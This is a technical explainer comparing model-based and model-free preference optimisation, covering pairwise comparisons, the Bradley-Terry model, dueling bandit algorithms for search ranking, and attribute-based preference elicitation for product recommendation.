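# Model-based and model-free preference optimisation compared

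## Learning what people prefer by asking them to compare

Preference optimisation means finding or building something that suits a person's wishes when nobody has written those wishes down as a formula. It may be a page of search results, a laptop, the gait of a powered leg brace or a chatbot's answers. The usual evidence is the pairwise comparison, or duel, in which a system shows a person two options and the person says which is better.

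A system can use the answers in two ways. Model-based methods fit a function that describes what the person values, then pick the option that function scores highest. Model-free methods search for the best option directly from the outcomes of the comparisons, keeping options that win and dropping options that lose. The distinction is not sharp, because some methods fit a model only to aid the search, and researchers use "model-free" in two senses that do not always apply to the same method.

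### Why comparisons and not scores

Scores seem more informative than comparisons, because the scores of two options show which is higher, while a list of winners is not enough to recover the scores. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested this reasoning with seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online jobs. Each task went to 100 people, some of whom gave numbers while others said which of two items had the larger number. The researchers then turned the numbers into comparisons and counted the mistakes in both sets.

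People who compared the areas of circles directly were wrong 6% of the time, against 18% for comparisons inferred from the numbers people gave. For distances between cities, the error rates were 17% and 46%. Direct comparison was faster and had a lower error rate in all seven tasks. The difference in error was slight for advertising taglines (29% against 31%), where error meant disagreement between people because taglines have no correct answer. Shah and colleagues' explanation is that people do not compare two things by scoring each and subtracting.

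Scores also mean different things to different people. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgement on a five-point scale, annotators' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and their share of extreme scores (ones and fives) ranged from 10% to 81%. Annotators agreed more closely when they compared items. The rank correlation between one annotator and the group ranged from 0.777 to 0.923 for comparisons and from 0.714 to 0.870 for scores. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), eight annotators agreed with each other on 95% of comparisons, but many of the pairs differed widely in quality, which made them easy to compare.

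Something similar seems to hold for language models acting as judges. *Multi-Dimensional Comparative Scale Construction for Efficient Personalized Subjective Judgment in High-Traffic Applications* (2026) reports that a scale built from five models' comparisons matched the order of human ratings 2.0 to 5.6 percentage points more often than direct scores from two of those models did. Some of that gap may come from pooling five judges.

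Scores are still useful. Goldberger and Rudi (2026), in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, point out that a few thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings quickly show roughly where an option stands, while a comparison between the two worst options is almost wasted. They use ratings first, then comparisons to separate the close contenders.

Comparisons also leave out how much better the winner is. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) imagined two chatbots answering three prompts. One chatbot corrects a dangerous medical error on the first prompt, and the other has slightly better style on the remaining two. The stylish one wins two comparisons to one, although almost anyone would prefer the safe one. They proved that no algorithm that uses only comparisons can always select the preferred language model in such cases. To address this, they asked annotators how much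 they would pay for the better answer, which the annotators said took 6–10% longer per question.

### What one answer carries

A comparison has two possible answers, so it carries at most one bit of information. Ten options can be ranked in 3,628,800 different orders, and identifying one of them takes about 21.8 bits, so at least 22 questions are needed in the worst case. For *m* options, this minimum grows in proportion to *m* log *m*, a rate that ordinary merge sort achieves, as *Eliciting Single-Peaked Preferences Using Comparison Queries* (2014) notes. Finding only the best of ten options needs only nine questions if the person answers consistently, because every other option has to lose once.

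Known structure among the options can reduce the number of questions needed to rank them. If the options lie along a line, as political parties might, and a person likes them less the further they lie from a favourite point, the number of questions needed for a full ranking grows only in proportion to the number of options. *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons* (2011) treats options as points in a space of *d* dimensions and derives a lower bound on the order of 2*d* log₂ *n* questions for *n* options. For 1,000 options, the lower bound is about 8,530 questions with no structure and about 40 with two dimensions. The number actually needed can be higher, because some arrangements of the points require at least *n* − 1 questions, or 999 for 1,000 options.

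A person's answer to a comparison gives less than one bit of information because people waver and make mistakes. If someone picks the better of two options three times in four, each answer gives about 0.19 bits of information about which is better.

### The preference matrix and the Bradley-Terry model

Since the same question can get different answers on different days, researchers describe preferences by probabilities. The preference matrix is a table of the chance that each option beats each other option. Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul (2018), in *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits*, organise their survey of the field around the assumptions that different methods make about this table. Here is one for three options, where each row gives the chance that the option on the left wins:

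| | against A | against B | against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| **B** | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| **C** | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.50 |

A system estimates each entry in the preference matrix as the share of duels one option has won against another. If A has beaten B in 22 of 30 duels, the estimate is 0.73. Option A is the Condorcet winner, meaning it beats every other option in more than half of their comparisons. Some matrices have no such winner, because preferences can run in a cycle.

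A utility function is a more compact description. It gives each option one number, and options with higher numbers are preferred. To connect utilities with wavering answers, most work uses the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance of preferring one option is the logistic function of the difference in utilities:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u(A) − u(B)))

Let A, B and C have utilities 2, 1 and 0. The difference between A and B is 1, so A beats B with probability 1 / (1 + e^−1) = 0.731. The difference between A and C is 2, so A beats C with probability 0.881. These are the numbers in the table above.

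Only differences between utilities enter the formula, so adding the same constant to every utility changes nothing. A hundred options therefore have 99 free utilities, whereas their preference matrix has 4,950 separate entries. With so few parameters, the model can only represent preferences whose odds multiply. If A beats B at odds of 2.72 to 1 and B beats C at the same odds, A has to beat C at 7.39 to 1. If A in fact beats C only 60% of the time, no choice of utilities reproduces all three numbers. The model is then misspecified, meaning that it cannot represent the true preferences.

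Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that in this case, given enough data, the fit settles on the Bradley-Terry probabilities closest to the true ones, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data. So two teams that study the same person but choose different pairs can end up with different utilities.

The logistic curve is also nearly flat at its ends. When one option wins almost every duel, further duels provide very little information about how large its lead is. Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes (2026), in *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits*, measure this flatness by the inverse of the curve's smallest relevant slope. This constant exceeds 22,000 when utilities run from −5 to 5. Whitfill and Slocum's complaint applies here because fixing an obvious spelling mistake and removing dangerous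 medical advice may both win nearly every duel, and the Bradley-Terry model then treats the two improvements as equally important.

### What to assume

The choice between a matrix and a utility function determines how much one answer affects the estimates for other pairs. Suppose a person prefers A to B, C to D, and then B to C. If each pair has its own independent number, the third answer changes only the estimate for B and C. If each option has one utility, then as Goldberger and Rudi explain, the third answer raises the estimate for B and with it the estimate for A, and lowers those for C and D. A now looks better than D, though nobody has compared them.

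When there are too many options to learn a separate utility for each, methods compute utility from the options' features. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) models the utility of a response as a weighted sum of its features, so each answer shows only whether the weighted difference between two responses is positive or negative. If laptops are described by price, weight and battery life, such a system has three feature weights to learn, however many laptops the shop sells. A less restrictive approach assumes only that utility is a smooth function, meaning that similar options have similar utilities, and doesn't fix a formula. This approach usually uses a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions.

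More structure buys faster learning when it is right, and more ways to be wrong when it is not.

### What to look for

Methods also differ in their goals. The Stanford course *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* distinguishes measuring preferences accurately from making good decisions now. A system may need a function that predicts new comparisons, or it may need only the best option. It may also have to serve people well while it is still learning, as a search engine must.

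These goals require very different numbers of duels. Busa-Fekete and colleagues describe this for the Mallows model, in which a person's rankings scatter around one central ranking. Finding the top option takes a number of duels roughly proportional to the number of options, and finding the central ranking takes a logarithmic factor more. Closely estimating the whole distribution of rankings takes an extremely large number of duels, even when there are few options.

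For a system that serves people as it learns, the standard measure is regret, the total loss from showing or choosing options worse than the best one. Busa-Fekete and colleagues give the most common definition for duels. The regret of a duel is the average of the best option's margins over the two options shown, where a margin is the best option's chance of winning minus one half. In the example, A's margin over B is 0.231 and its margin over C is 0.381. Showing B and C together therefore gives a regret of (0.231 + 0.381) / 2 = 0.306, and showing A and B gives 0.116. Showing A against itself gives zero regret but no new information. A stricter version of regret counts only the worse option shown, and a more lenient one counts only the better, so A and B together have zero regret under the lenient version. Ben Yahmed and colleagues, like others who assume a utility function, measure the same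 loss in utilities.

When only the final choice matters, the measure is sample complexity, the number of duels a system needs to identify the best option with a given confidence, such as 95%. Every duel counts equally, whichever options it compares. A related term, sample efficiency, means how good a result a method achieves for a given number of answered questions.

Close contests account for most of the sample complexity. *The Sampling Complexity of Condorcet Winner Identification in Dueling Bandits* (Saad, Thuot and Verzelen, 2026) starts from a bound in which each rival adds an amount proportional to one divided by its squared margin. B adds 18.7 and C adds 6.9. If A beat B only 51% of the time, B alone would add 10,000. Saad and colleagues found that a system can sometimes avoid these comparisons by finding another option that beats B soundly. If C beats B 80% of the time, B is not the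 Condorcet winner, so the system doesn't need to resolve the near-tie between A and B. This doesn't help under the Bradley-Terry model, where the best option is always every rival's strongest opponent.

Minimising regret involves a trade-off between exploring (trying uncertain options to learn about them) and exploiting (using the option that looks best so far). In the example with three options, suppose C has already dropped out and 1,000 rounds remain. The system compares A with B for a while, then commits to whichever has won more often.

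- **After 3 duels** it commits to B by bad luck about 18% of the time, and then loses 0.231 in every remaining round. The expected regret is about 41.
- **After 35 duels** it picks the wrong option less than twice in a thousand times. The duels themselves cost about 4, and the expected total is about 4.4.
- **If it never commits**, it makes no final mistake, but it shows B in every round and runs up a regret of about 116.

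The margin of 0.231 is not known in advance, so neither is the right stopping point. Dueling bandit algorithms are largely ways of finding that point as the comparisons come in.

### Four families of methods

Four research traditions combine these assumptions and goals in different ways. Active learning selects each question by how much its answer would reveal about an unknown function. Preference elicitation, which developed around decision support and voting, continues the questions until there is enough information to recommend something or rank the alternatives. Dueling bandit algorithms choose two options to compare at a time, called "arms" after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine. Preferential Bayesian optimisation searches a space of designs or settings using as few comparisons as possible.

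| Approach | Usual assumption | Usual goal |
|---|---|---|
| Active learning | Utility function over features | A function that predicts new comparisons |
| Preference elicitation | Utility function over features | A good recommendation, sometimes a full ranking |
| Dueling bandits | Independent pairs; a utility function when options are very many | Low regret while learning, or the best option |
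| Preferential Bayesian optimisation | Smooth utility function | The best option |

The table gives typical cases, and many papers differ from them. Work on dueling bandits varies the most. Ben Yahmed and colleagues describe one line of work that learns a preference matrix for a finite set of options, and another that assumes a utility function to handle large or infinite sets.

### Why Bayesian optimisation sits between the camps

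Bayesian optimisation aims only to find a good option, but it fits a model to do so. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization* (Frazier, 2018) describes how the method builds a surrogate, a fitted model with a measure of its own uncertainty, and uses an acquisition rule to choose the next query based on the surrogate's estimates and uncertainty. In the preferential version, the query is a duel and the surrogate models the person's utility function.

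The acquisition rule is what makes the difference. Wu and Gardner (2026), in *Knowledge Gradient for Preference Learning*, study a rule that considers a possible duel, works out how the surrogate would change after either answer, and asks how far the highest predicted utility would rise on average. A duel between two poor options may reveal a good deal about the utility function and still score zero, because neither answer would change which option looks best. An active learner might well ask that question. (Goldberger and Rudi regard this as short-sighted even for a search, since an answer that leaves the leader in place can still show what to ask next.)

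The surrogate only needs to be accurate near the best options, so it is risky to reuse as a general account of what the person values. It can also be replaced without changing the rest of the loop. *DT-PBO* (2025) replaces the usual Gaussian process with a small decision tree that people can read, and finds good options at a competitive rate on eight test functions.

### Two meanings of "model-free"

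In one sense, a method is model-free, or more clearly utility-free, if it assumes no utility function behind the answers. An example is a dueling bandit algorithm that only estimates the entries of a preference matrix. *Function-free Optimization via Comparison Oracles* (2026) supports this approach by arguing that many different utility functions fit the same preferences, so choosing one adds information that the comparisons did not contain.

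The other sense comes from training AI systems. A policy is the rule a system uses to choose its actions; for a language model, it is the distribution over responses to a prompt. The standard method first fits a reward model, a utility function learned from comparisons, and then uses it to train the policy. A method that updates the policy directly from the comparisons, without fitting a reward model, is reward-model-free.

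Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular way of training language models, still relies on a utility function, although it does not use an explicit reward model. According to *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* (2024), DPO derives its training objective from the Bradley-Terry model and a formula for the best policy under a given reward. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the utility function as an implicit reward difference that takes the place of an explicit reward model. If the Bradley-Terry assumption is false, the error can affect DPO just as it can affect a reward model.

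Conversely, a method can do without a utility function and still train a separate model that takes two options and predicts which will win. Ben Yahmed and colleagues mention one such utility-free algorithm, which learns the preference matrix within a chosen class of functions.

"Model-free" has a third meaning in reinforcement learning, the study of systems that learn by acting. There it usually means that a method doesn't learn a model of how actions in its environment lead from one situation to the next. Zhang, Wei and Ying (2024) call their algorithm model-free in this sense in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*. The algorithm also trains no reward model, but it assumes that every course of action has an expected reward. They class an earlier algorithm, which trains no reward model either, as model-based because it learns how the environment behaves.

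Assuming an underlying reward can change which option counts as best. In an example adapted from Zhang and colleagues, one action gives a reward of 10 with probability 0.1 and 0.9 otherwise, while another always gives 1. The first action averages 1.81 but loses nine out of ten comparisons with the second. A utility-free method that looks for the Condorcet winner will therefore choose the second. Zhang and colleagues want to choose the first, so they have people compare batches of outcomes, which makes its higher average visible.

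## Finding the best search result with dueling bandits

A search engine orders documents with a ranker, a function that scores each document against the user's query. An operator with several rankers needs to know which one serves users best. Clicks are the easiest evidence to collect, but people tend to click on results near the top of the page whether or not they are relevant, so raw click counts partly measure position. In *Interactively Optimizing Information Retrieval Systems as a Dueling Bandits Problem*, Yue and Joachims (2009) proposed learning only from comparisons between two rankers. In their formulation, regret reflects the share of users who would have preferred the best ranker to the ones they got.

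### Turning clicks into duels

A duel between rankers relies on interleaving, which merges two result lists into one and credits each click to the ranker that supplied the result. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Power of Interleaving and Counterfactual Evaluation for Airbnb Search Ranking*, describe the version that Airbnb uses. For example, the current ranker might return homes a, b, c, d, e and a new one b, c, a, f, g, with a coin flip putting the current ranker first. Each ranker contributes its highest home not yet on the list. The current ranker adds a and the new one adds b, and the source of each is recorded. Both rankers have c next, so it is added but counts for neither. The current ranker then adds d and the new one adds f. The user sees a, b, c, d, f, and booking f counts in favour of the new ranker.

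This is a form of team-draft interleaving, named after the way captains pick sports teams. An older method, balanced interleaving, can credit one click to both rankers, and it can favour one ranker when the two lists differ only by a small shift. Probabilistic interleaving removes that bias by picking results at random, with higher-ranked results more likely to be picked, but it can change the results page a lot.

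The usual alternative is an A/B test, which shows each ranker to a separate group of users. Airbnb's interleaving reached similar statistical power with about a fiftieth of the traffic, and the two kinds of test agreed on the better ranker in 82% of 29 comparisons. *Debiased balanced interleaving at Amazon Search* reports a 60-fold gain in sensitivity across ten experiments. Duels between rankers therefore need much less traffic than A/B tests, though they sometimes pick the worse ranker.

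Yue and Joachims' own algorithm represents a ranker as a list of feature weights. It nudges the weights in a random direction, duels the new version against the old one, and moves a small step in that direction if the new one wins. It uses no reward model and never estimates a utility, but its guarantee assumes that the duel results come from a hidden utility function with a single peak. In a simulation with 367 weights and ten million duels, it reached at most 0.596 on a standard ranking score with a maximum of 1, while a conventional method trained on labelled documents reached 0.612.

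*The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem* (Yue, Broder and colleagues) replaced the continuous space of weights with a finite list of K rankers. The algorithms below all address this version of the problem.

### Judges at 36 cents a question

In *Human Preferences as Dueling Bandits*, Yan, Luo and colleagues (2022) applied the framework to the search results themselves to find the best responses to each query. Researchers could then test search systems by how high they place those responses. Modern rankers fill the top places with relevant passages, so labels such as "highly relevant" no longer separate good systems from better ones, but people can still pick out small differences when they see two passages side by side.

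A busy search engine can repeat the same duel thousands of times at little cost, but Yan and colleagues used paid judges. They paid nearly 36 cents per judgment and needed a new person each time they repeated a pair. They counted judgments instead of regret because showing a paid judge two poor passages does no harm.

They set three requirements for an algorithm. The number of judgments should grow roughly in proportion to the number of candidates, the algorithm has to cope with ties, and it should need few judgments overall and few of any one pair. Ties are common in practice. For the query "Who is Jaffe?", the top five passages included biographies of two different actors named Jaffe, and even many more judges might not settle which is better.

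### Relative upper confidence bound

Zoghi, Whiteson and colleagues (2013), in *Relative Upper Confidence Bound for the K-Armed Dueling Bandit Problem*, introduced one of the standard algorithms for the K-option problem, known as RUCB. It keeps a table of how often each option has beaten each other option, and in every round it takes four steps:

1. Compute the win rate for each pair and put bounds around it.
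2. Choose a champion at random from the options that might still beat every rival, meaning those with no upper bound below one half. If there are none, choose from all the options.
3. Choose as challenger the option with the highest upper bound on its chance of beating the champion.
4. Run the duel and update the table.

The bounds are p ± √(α ln t / n), where p is the share of duels that one option has won against the other, n is the number of duels between them, t is the current round number, and α sets how cautious the algorithm is. At round 100 with α = 0.51, winning 21 of 30 duels gives 0.70 ± 0.28. This range, 0.42 to 0.98, includes one half, so the pair is undecided. Winning 56 of 80 duels gives 0.70 ± 0.17, which is entirely above one half.

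Suppose three rankers have fought 99 duels with these results:

| Pair | Record | Upper bound for the first | Upper bound for the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 21–9 | 0.98 | 0.58 |
| A against C | 32–8 | 1.04 | 0.44 |
| B against C | 20–9 | 0.97 | 0.59 |

C cannot be champion because its upper bound against A is only 0.44, but A and B both can. If RUCB picks A, the strongest challenger is B, with an upper bound of 0.58. If it picks B, the strongest challenger is A, at 0.98. Either way, the next duel is A against B, the only pair still relevant to deciding which option is best.

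If A keeps winning 70% of these duels, B's upper bound falls below one half after about 33 more, leaving A as the only possible champion. The algorithm fixes A's chance of beating itself at one half, which is now higher than any challenger's upper bound, so A duels itself and the regret stops growing.

It stops only for a while, because ln t keeps rising until B's upper bound is above one half again and another duel follows. To keep B out, the number of A–B duels has to keep up with α ln t / 0.2², where 0.2 is A's margin over B. This requires 88 duels by round 1,000, 117 by round 10,000 and 176 by round one million. The logarithm in the regret bounds comes from this growth. Each A–B duel adds 0.1 to the regret, so these duels add about 18 over a million rounds.

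Zoghi and colleagues tested RUCB on up to 64 rankers, each of which sorted documents by a single feature such as PageRank. They simulated clicks from relevance labels. Over as many as 4.5 million rounds, RUCB accumulated a fifth to a tenth of the regret of Condorcet SAVAGE, a strong earlier method. It also didn't require the number of rounds to be set in advance.

### Double Thompson sampling

Because RUCB relies on optimistic estimates, it uses up duels on unlikely challengers. Thompson sampling, a method from 1933, explores randomly. It draws a value for each unknown quantity from the current probability distribution, then acts as if those values were true. It still occasionally tries an option that is probably worse, with a frequency that roughly matches the probability that the option is better.

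Wu and Liu (2016), in *Double Thompson Sampling for Dueling Bandits*, adapted the method to duels. The algorithm models each pair's unknown win probability with a beta distribution, whose parameters are *w* + 1 and *l* + 1 after *w* wins and *l* losses. The distribution narrows as duels accumulate. To choose the first option, the algorithm uses RUCB's upper bounds to set aside options that are unlikely to be the best, draws a win probability for every pair, and picks the remaining option that beats the most others in that draw. To choose the second, it makes a fresh draw of each option's chance against the first, with the first's chance against itself fixed at one half, and picks the highest. It skips any option already shown to beat the first, since that duel would add little information.

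The two draws are independent, so the same option can be drawn twice. The algorithm can therefore settle on comparing the best option with itself, but it must not settle on the wrong option too early, because duels between an option and itself cannot correct the mistake.

In the example above, where A leads B by 21 to 9, RUCB is certain to duel A against B next. Double Thompson sampling instead duels A against itself in about 97% of rounds, because a draw from the beta distribution puts B ahead only about 1.5% of the time. If the record were only 2 to 1, a draw would put the trailing option ahead 31% of the time.

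The upper bounds help rule out an option that beats most rivals but loses to the best one. Suppose the best option wins only 50.1% of its duels with each rival, while a second option loses narrowly to the best and always beats everyone else. The second option will rank first in most of the sampled matrices for a long time. Repeated duels between the two eventually bring the upper bound on its chance of beating the best one below one half, which removes it.

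Wu and Liu compared the algorithm with nine earlier ones, including RUCB, on a matrix for five rankers from Microsoft search data. The algorithm had the lowest regret when there was a Condorcet winner. They also found that the upper bounds seldom removed any options. When several options tied for best, the algorithm kept exploring all of them, and a second version that breaks ties by estimated regret did better.

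### What the guarantees assume

Most of these algorithms come with a proof that regret grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds, T. They differ in what they assume about the preference matrix and in how regret depends on K.

| Algorithm | Assumption | Growth of regret |
|---|---|---|
| Interleaved Filter | A full order with regular margins | K log T |
| RUCB | A Condorcet winner | K² log T, later K log T |
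| RMED | A Condorcet winner | K log T, with the best possible constant |
| Double Thompson sampling | No ties | K² log T |

Interleaved Filter, by Yue, Broder and colleagues, compares one option with all the rest, drops those that clearly lose, and replaces that option when another clearly beats it. Its assumptions are the strictest. If A beats B and B beats C, then A must beat C by at least the larger of the two margins and by no more than their sum. The Bradley-Terry model always satisfies both conditions.

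Zoghi and colleagues checked how often such assumptions hold. At every subset size, more than 97% of the subsets of their 64 rankers had a Condorcet winner. The share that could be fully ordered fell quickly as the subsets grew, because some rankers beat each other in cycles.

Komiyama, Honda and colleagues (2015), in *Regret Lower Bound and Optimal Algorithm in Dueling Bandit Problem*, worked out the least regret that any consistently good algorithm can have when there is a Condorcet winner. To rule out an option that beats some rival with probability *p* below one half, an algorithm needs about ln T / d(*p*) duels between them, where

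d(*p*) = *p* ln(2*p*) + (1 − *p*) ln(2(1 − *p*)).

For B, which beats A 30% of the time, d is 0.082, which gives 168 duels over a million rounds, close to RUCB's 176. The lower bound for the whole problem adds up the regret from ruling out each option, using the rival that keeps that regret lowest. The RMED algorithm matches this bound in the long run.

Halving the best option's margin over a rival roughly quadruples the duels needed to rule that rival out, but each duel adds half as much regret, so the total regret only doubles. Komiyama and colleagues give a matrix of win rates for six rankers from the arXiv search engine, in which the best ranker wins between 54% and 61% of its duels against each rival. In a run of a million queries, ruling out the rival that loses to it only 54% of the time takes about 4,300 duels. The matrix also departs from the Bradley-Terry model. The second-best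 ranker beats the fourth slightly more often than the best one does (55% against 54%, which could be noise), and the fourth and sixth are tied.

These formulas describe long-run behaviour, and some are uninformative for realistic numbers of duels. Zoghi and colleagues ran RUCB with α = 0.51, just above the minimum of 0.5 for their main guarantee. With 16 options and 95% confidence, that guarantee allows for an initial period of about 10²⁷¹ rounds in which nothing is guaranteed. At α = 1, the period is about 15,000 rounds. The case for using 0.51 comes from experiments.

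Wu and Liu improve their bound to K log T + K² log log T when there is a Condorcet winner and a no-ties condition also holds. For 100 options and a million rounds, ignoring constants, the first term is about 1,400 and the second about 26,000.

### How the algorithms did with human judgments

Yan and colleagues found no algorithm whose guarantee fitted their task. Human judgments violate the no-ties assumption, and when two passages tie for best, there is no Condorcet winner. Many of the bounds also become infinite, because they divide by the gap, which is zero in a tie. Earlier studies did find that trained judges' preferences are very nearly transitive, which is more than RUCB requires. Since no guarantee fitted, the team simulated several algorithms to see how they would perform without one.

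There were 100 candidates and a budget of 1,000 judgments. In the ordered case, the better candidate of any pair won 75% of the time. In the tied case, two equally good candidates each beat the other 98 with probability 75%, and those 98 were all equal. Each algorithm ran 1,000 times on each case.

| Algorithm | Found the best, ordered case | Found at least one of the best, tied case | Most judgments of one pair, ordered case |
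|---|---|---|---|
| Double Thompson sampling | 12.4% | 71.7% | 4–24 |
| MergeDTS | 10.8% | 63.9% | 31–93 |
| Round-Efficient Dueling Bandits | 14.1% | 76.9% | 2–5 |
| Pruning by win share | 50.2% | 76.0% | 2–5 |
| The same with an extra final round | 51.0% | 81.4% | 3–6 |

MergeDTS runs a form of double Thompson sampling within small batches and merges the batches as it eliminates candidates. It was used in place of RUCB and other algorithms that need a Condorcet winner. Round-Efficient Dueling Bandits assumes that each candidate has a hidden strength, so it isn't utility-free.

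The pruning method came from an earlier paper on search evaluation and has no theoretical guarantee. It pairs each candidate with at least seven random others, keeps those that win at least half of their comparisons, and repeats until nine or fewer remain. Then it compares every remaining pair once and returns the candidate with the most wins, or several if they tie. With 100 initial candidates, the rounds take about 350, 175, 88 and 44 judgments. The total stayed between 599 and 759.

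Contrary to Yan and colleagues' expectation, the ordered case is harder than the tied case because its top candidates have almost the same record against the field. The best one wins 75% of its comparisons with random opponents and the second-best wins 74.5%. In the tied case, the two winners each win about 75% and every other candidate wins just below 50%. Many of the pruning method's errors in the ordered case were near misses, as it returned the second-best candidate in 323 runs and the third-best in 213.

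The pruning method's success rate somewhat overstates its accuracy, because nearly half of its runs returned two or more candidates tied for first. In the ordered case, about a third of all the candidates it returned were the right one, still well above the 12% for double Thompson sampling.

The budget explains much of the gap. Yan and colleagues ran double Thompson sampling with α = 0.87. At round 1,000, the formula for the bounds requires about 96 duels between two candidates to remove one that loses 75% of them, but no pair had more than 24. The algorithm is built to keep regret low over a million clicks, so it makes little progress in 1,000 judgments. The pruning method drops candidates after seven comparisons, so it can lose the best one. The best candidate has about a 7% chance of being dropped in any one round, and roughly a one in four chance of being dropped before the final.

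The team then used the pruning method, with the extra final round, on 50 queries from a 2021 evaluation of search systems. Each query had between 5 and 130 candidate passages. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk supplied 10,697 usable judgments at a total cost of $3,830.41. Every set of ten real comparisons came with three test comparisons between a known good answer and an off-topic passage. The team discarded the work of anyone who got more than a quarter of the tests wrong.

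The collection contained exact duplicates, which the team noticed only afterwards, and these provided an unplanned test of how the method handles ties. If a passage came first, its copy should also have finished near the top. For the ten queries where the pruning rounds could have removed a copy of the top passage, 9 of the 12 copies reached the top five. The first pruning round removed one copy.

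The results of the two final rounds, in which different judges compared the same pairs, agreed less well, with the same best passage on only 22 of the 50 queries. Merging the judgments cut the number of passages in first place from 75 to 66, but a third round might well have changed the winners again. So few judgments can establish only that a passage is "probably best".

### Doing without a utility function

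A utility-free method can find the best option even when no set of utilities would reproduce the preference matrix. This may be true of the arXiv rankers, and it is true of Yan and colleagues' ordered case, where the best candidate beats the second 75% of the time and the second beats the third 75% of the time. From those figures, the Bradley-Terry model implies that the best beats the third 90% of the time, but the true figure is 75%. The model can still choose the best candidate despite this error. If judges compare every pair equally often, the fitted utilities rank the candidates by total wins, which gives the correct order here.

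In a model-free method, each judgment informs only one pair, so 1,000 judgments can cover at most about a fifth of the 4,950 pairs among a hundred passages. RMED begins by comparing every pair once, which would take almost five times that many judgments. If someone adds a new passage to the pool, the earlier judgments provide no information about how it compares with the others. Methods that compute utility from features can rate the new passage immediately, and their regret bounds depend on the number of features instead of the number of passages, K.

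That ability is also useful when the people answering are customers. An algorithm that looks for informative duels may show someone two bad options. *Conservative Dueling Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, 2026) limits how often this can happen by comparing the algorithm with a baseline, an existing system of acceptable quality. Each option's score is its chance of beating the best one available, so the highest possible score is 0.5. At every round, the scores of the better option in each pair so far must add up to at least a set fraction of the baseline's total. If the baseline scores 0.4 each time and the fraction is 90%, the total after 100 rounds must be at least 36.

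For utilities that are weighted sums of features, their algorithm proposes the most informative pair among the options that could still be best. It shows that pair only if its estimates guarantee that the total will stay high enough. Otherwise it shows the baseline's option with an informative partner. Any pair that includes the baseline's option is safe, because only the better of the two counts. Pairing that option with itself would be equally safe but would provide no information.

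The regret grows with the square root of T, and the constraint adds an amount that does not grow with T. In simulations, the algorithm met the constraint in every round, while the unconstrained version broke it early in nearly all settings.

Deb and colleagues rely on the Bradley-Terry model throughout. Their safety check has to put a lower limit on the quality of two options that may never have been compared. This is possible only because every earlier answer helps estimate the same feature weights. If each pair had its own independent probability, an algorithm could, from the start, safely show only pairs that include the baseline's option.

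## Choosing a product with preference elicitation

An online shop may stock several hundred laptops, while a buyer may answer only five questions before losing patience. Five pairwise comparisons would cover at most ten laptops. Preference elicitation therefore usually uses a utility function over attributes, so that each answer affects the estimates for the whole catalogue.

### Building a utility function from attributes

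The simplest form is an additive utility function, which scores each attribute separately and adds up the scores. Braziunas and Boutilier (2005), in *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models*, write it as

u(x) = λ₁v₁(x₁) + λ₂v₂(x₂) + … + λₙvₙ(xₙ)

where vᵢ rates the level of one attribute from 0 (worst) to 1 (best) and λᵢ is that attribute's weight. Suppose a shop describes laptops by three attributes with five levels each. That allows 125 different laptops, and a utility function with no structure needs 123 numbers once the best and worst laptops have utilities of 1 and 0. An additive function needs 11, which are the three middle levels of each attribute and two free weights (the third follows because the weights add up to 1).

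To fill in the scale for battery life, a system can ask the buyer to choose between a middling battery and a gamble that gives the best battery with probability *p* and the worst one otherwise. If the buyer is indifferent when *p* is 0.7, the middling battery scores 0.7. The buyer can ignore price and weight while answering. Only the weights λᵢ require questions about complete laptops.

An additive function cannot represent attributes that affect each other's value. Campigotto, Battiti and Passerini (2015), in *Learning Modulo Theories for preference elicitation in hybrid domains*, give the example of a house buyer who wants a garden only if there is no park nearby. Suppose that clean air also makes a park more enjoyable. A generalised additive utility function scores groups of attributes, which may overlap:

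u(garden, park, air) = u₁(garden, park) + u₂(park, air)

The overlap makes the separate scores ambiguous. If we add 5 to u₁ for every house near a park and subtract 5 from u₂ for the same houses, every total stays the same, but the order of the scores within u₁ can reverse. A question about gardens and parks therefore has no definite meaning until the air quality is fixed. Braziunas and Boutilier's procedure sets neighbouring attributes such as air quality to a default level and then asks about the group, so the buyer still doesn't have to think about the price or the nearest metro station. It ran fast enough for live use on a configuration problem with 26 attributes.

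### Recommending before the weights are known

A buyer is choosing among three laptops rated on quality and cheapness. The buyer's utility for each laptop is *w* × quality + (1 − *w*) × cheapness, where the weight *w* could be anything from 0 to 1.

| Laptop | Quality | Cheapness | Utility | Largest possible loss | Largest possible loss if the buyer prefers A to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | *w* | 1.0 | 0.1 |
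| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 − *w* | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Campigotto and colleagues distinguish two ways of making a recommendation while *w* is unknown. The first is to treat each answer as a constraint on the weights and recommend the option with the smallest worst-case loss, which is called the minimax regret rule. Regret here means the loss from a single recommendation, not the running total used in dueling bandits.

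Before the buyer answers any questions, B is the safe choice. It always gives 0.6 and no laptop can give more than 1, so the buyer loses at most 0.4. If the buyer then says that A is better than C, *w* must be at least 0.5. The worst case for A is now *w* = 0.5, where A gives 0.5 and B gives 0.6, so the buyer loses 0.1.

The system can stop there if a loss of 0.1 is acceptable, even though *w* could still be anywhere between 0.5 and 1. If it asks one more question and the buyer prefers A to B, *w* is above 0.6 and A is certainly the best of the three. Further questions would narrow the range of *w* without changing the recommendation. Elicitation can therefore end once the decision is settled, which may be long before the buyer's preferences are known precisely.

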